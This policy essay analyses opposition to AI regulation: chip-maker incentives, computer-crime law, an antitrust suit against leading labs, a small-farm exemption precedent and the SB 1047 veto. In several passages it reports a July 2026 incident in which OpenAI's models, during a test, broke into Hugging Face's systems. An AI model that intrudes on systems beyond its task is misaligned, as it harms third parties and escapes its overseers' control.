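Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs open models, so it profits when models are cheap. Suppose a customer pays a closed developer $10 for a task, of which $4 pays for chips. A hosting company offers the same task with a free model for $5, including $4 for chips. If the customer switches and buys two tasks, the closed developer loses the whole sale, but the customer still spends $10 and spending on chips doubles from $4 to $8.

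Nvidia also sells to the closed developers, and would lose some of that business if free models made huge training runs unprofitable. But it has another reason to want many small customers. Very large buyers can demand discounts or design their own chips, as Google does, while small hosting companies can't.

The other signatories had interests of their own. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers on which people run open models, Hugging Face hosts the models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that want to avoid paying OpenAI. Several signatories, including Nvidia and Microsoft, are larger than OpenAI or Anthropic, so the campaign did not simply set small companies against big ones. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, so these three can profit whether customers choose open or closed models.

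Bruce Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists appear on this side of the dispute too. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation have supported open software for decades and have little to gain from chip sales, while Nvidia has a great deal to gain. If Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to check his claims about danger, Huang's is a reason to check the claim that open models are safer, but neither interest is a reason to reject those claims. Start-ups would benefit from cheap models even though Nvidia would benefit more.

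### Whether computer-crime law is enough

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has argued that existing computer-crime law is enough. This position appeals to supporters of open models because it puts the responsibility on whoever uses a model to break into a computer and leaves people free to publish weights.

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. It covers a criminal who downloads a model and tells it to hack a bank. The police still have to find the criminal, who may be in a country that won't help.

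The July break-in fits the statute less well. No OpenAI employee told the models to attack Hugging Face, and a model can't be a defendant. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI intended the intrusion. That would be difficult, because letting the test continue after a warning, as staff did, shows carelessness rather than intent. Hugging Face could sue for negligence instead, but the damages might be small because the harm was limited.

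Computer-crime law also applies only after someone has broken in. It doesn't require a developer to secure a test, monitor its models or report a near miss. So Delangue's argument is stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents like the one his own company suffered. Even for misuse, the threat of prison is a poor substitute for testing if one attack could do billions of dollars of damage.

### The antitrust suit and the request for an exemption

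Opponents can also sue under competition law. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development and that this makes a subscription worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

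The subscribers date most of the alleged agreement to 12 September. Amodei published his essay on slowing AI that day, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it within hours. They also treat the employees' July letter as an earlier stage of the same coordination. The subscribers object only to competitors deciding together to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself, asking for regulation or requesting an antitrust exemption.

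Proving an agreement will be hard. The Supreme Court decided in 2007 that parallel behaviour alone is not enough even to get such a case started, and each company could say that it liked Amodei's essay and made its own plans. The subscribers can quote Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". But he meant confidence in safety, and providing that is not obviously a promise to slow down.

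If the subscribers prove an agreement, safety may be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the court refused to consider whether competition was good for the public. News outlets had reported no ruling in the subscribers' case by early December.

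None of the four competes with the companies, and competitors have little reason to join the suit. If the leaders slowed down, a start-up would have more time to catch up. The suit protects customers, and it helps rivals only if the leaders would use their meetings to exclude those rivals. It could also increase the demand for regulation, since companies that can't legally agree to slow down have to ask the government to make them.

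The leaders also met resistance when they asked for an antitrust exemption. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days after his essay, Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be suspicious of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. "They're asking for barriers to entry," he said, adding that this was his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. In October the administration was still describing the request as digging a moat, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

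Ferguson is right that combining rules that keep out newcomers with an agreement among existing companies is worse than either alone. The rules do less harm if the existing companies still have to compete with one another, and the agreement does less harm if newcomers can undercut it. But his argument is much weaker against a waiver that covers only conversations about safety than against a general exemption.

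The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether AI companies needed special protection to slow down together. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue, and several experts favoured this. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. Guidance is easier to reverse than an exemption because officials can withdraw it without an act of Congress.

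### The small-farm exemption of 2011

Small producers have won exemptions after worse incidents than the July break-in. In 2006, bagged spinach contaminated with *E. coli* made about 200 Americans ill and killed at least three. Investigators linked salmonella from a peanut company to nine deaths in 2008 and 2009, and in 2010 two Iowa egg producers recalled more than half a billion eggs. Congress responded with the Food Safety Modernization Act, which President Obama signed on 4 January 2011. The act required the Food and Drug Administration to set safety standards for growing fruit and vegetables.

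Small farmers feared that they would have to do the same paperwork and testing as companies that supplied the whole country. Jon Tester, a senator from Montana who was also an organic farmer, and Kay Hagan, a senator from North Carolina, proposed an exemption for them. A farm would qualify if it met both of these conditions:

- Its average food sales over the previous three years were below $500,000 a year, adjusted for inflation.
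- More than half of those sales were directly to consumers, or to restaurants and shops in the same state or within 275 miles.

The senators had first asked for 400 miles but accepted less in negotiations, along with two safeguards. An exempt farm has to show customers its name and address, and the Food and Drug Administration can withdraw the exemption if it links the farm to an outbreak or finds dangerous conditions there. These concessions helped satisfy consumer groups, which wanted the law but had worried about a large gap in it.

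The large growers' trade associations had supported the bill, but turned against it when Senate leaders included the exemption. They argued that bacteria are just as dangerous on a small farm. They also had a commercial reason to object. In 2006 the government had warned people not to eat any fresh spinach, so every grower lost sales because of one contaminated batch. Californian growers of leafy vegetables had since adopted their own stricter standards, and an exemption would let small competitors avoid similar costs. The Senate still passed the bill with the exemption, by 73 votes to 25, on 30 November 2010.

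The case for the exemption depends on how far contaminated food travels. In its first proposal for the produce rules, in 2013, the government estimated that complying would cost a very small farm about $4,700 a year and a large one about $30,600. Suppose each farm has a one in 1,000 chance of contaminating its produce each year, and the rules remove that chance completely. If contaminated produce would make 20 people ill when it came from the small farm and 2,000 when it came from the large one, the rules would cost $235,000 per illness prevented at the small farm and $15,300 at the large one. A legislature could sensibly regulate the large farm and exempt the small one, even though a strawberry from either is equally risky to eat.

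The large growers were still right that food from small farms can kill people. In August 2011, strawberries from one Oregon farm, sold at roadside stands and farmers' markets, caused an outbreak that killed at least one person. Exempting small farms meant accepting some of this risk to keep them in business.

This reasoning only partly supports an exemption for small AI developers. A farm with $400,000 in sales can't feed the whole country, but a company with no sales can publish a model that millions of people download. The government can stop a farm from selling lettuce after an outbreak, whereas it can't withdraw a model from everyone who has a copy. So the precedent supports excusing small developers from annual audits and reports, which cost them a lot and prevent little, but not from testing for dangerous abilities before they release weights.

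The farmers got their exemption in the original law, so unlike the small toymakers, they never had to pay to comply with the full rules while waiting for relief.

### The veto of SB 1047

Open-source advocates had their clearest victory over an AI bill in September 2024, when California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. If a developer broke the law and its model caused serious harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train it, and up to 30% for later violations.

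The threshold excluded almost every start-up. Many start-ups and their investors opposed the bill anyway, because the start-ups built products on open models from large companies such as Meta. They feared that a developer held responsible for other people's modified copies would stop publishing weights. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which later signed the July 2026 letter, campaigned against the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress and prominent researchers such as Fei-Fei Li.

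Wiener met some of their objections before the final vote. The amended bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would be responsible for the result instead of the original developer. Wiener also dropped a proposed new state agency and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it by large majorities.

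Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also thought it should consider whether a model was used in risky settings. This was nearly the opposite of the start-ups' complaint. His reasoning implied that California's next law should cover more small developers, but SB 53 kept the same compute threshold and put most of its duties on the largest companies.

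The veto message therefore doesn't reliably show who persuaded him. It also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests he was thinking about the state's economy. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, and OpenAI warned that it could drive companies out of California. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was trying to catch up with OpenAI, supported the bill. Most leading developers wanted the same result as the small rivals, so the veto wasn't a victory for those rivals over them. It fits at least as well with the view that company influence mostly weakens regulation.

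Newsom vetoed the bill before any serious AI incident had occurred. A veto would have been politically riskier a month after a break-in like the one in July 2026. He also kept a milder law possible by asking experts, including Li, to advise the state, and he signed one, SB 53, a year later. The veto delayed regulation by a year and removed the duties that open-weight developers feared most.

### When resistance works

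The farmers succeeded partly because they asked for something precise. Senate leaders could add a limit in dollars and miles to the food bill without changing its purpose, and opponents could bargain over the number of miles. The July signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions", but an official could agree and still ban Kimi K3. They would have given legislators a provision to adopt or bargain over if they had proposed, for example, that no developer should have a duty to withdraw copies it doesn't control.

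Resistance is also more likely to succeed when it needs only a few people's agreement. SB 1047's opponents lost in both houses of the legislature but then won by persuading the governor. The farmers had two senators on their side when Senate leaders needed 60 votes to advance the bill and had only weeks before a new Congress. Open-source advocates had a similar advantage in July 2026, because the decision on Chinese models was the administration's to make, and Sacks, who advised the president, already agreed with them.

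Powerful allies matter, but they needn't be the leading firms. In California, the largest developers mostly sided with the open-source advocates. In the Senate, the large growers opposed the farmers, who won because they gave consumer groups enough safeguards to tolerate the exemption. Supporters of open models could try a similar bargain by accepting tests before release in return for protection from liability for other people's modifications. The July letter didn't offer safety advocates anything that specific.

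Resistance is harder after a recent disaster, but it can still succeed. In 2010, large suppliers had caused most of the food-poisoning outbreaks that people remembered, which made it easier to argue that a farm stand was a different problem. Similarly, open-source advocates could point out in 2026 that closed models had attacked Hugging Face. They would lose that argument if the next serious attack came from an open model.

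There is no good evidence that the July campaign changed a government decision. Officials were considering a ban on leading Chinese models before the letter, but if they never impose one, that would not show that the letter stopped them. A ban was hard to enforce, Sacks had attacked the idea five days earlier, and the president disliked regulation in general. In Congress, the SAFE AI Act still contains a liability clause that puts anyone who publishes weights at risk. The campaign had more visible effects on companies. OpenAI and Google signed a defence of open weights, and Amodei said publicly that he would not support a ban, which will make it more embarrassing for any of them to ask for one later. Better evidence of influence on the government would be a draft order that officials narrowed after 24 July, or an account from someone in the administration of why they dropped it.
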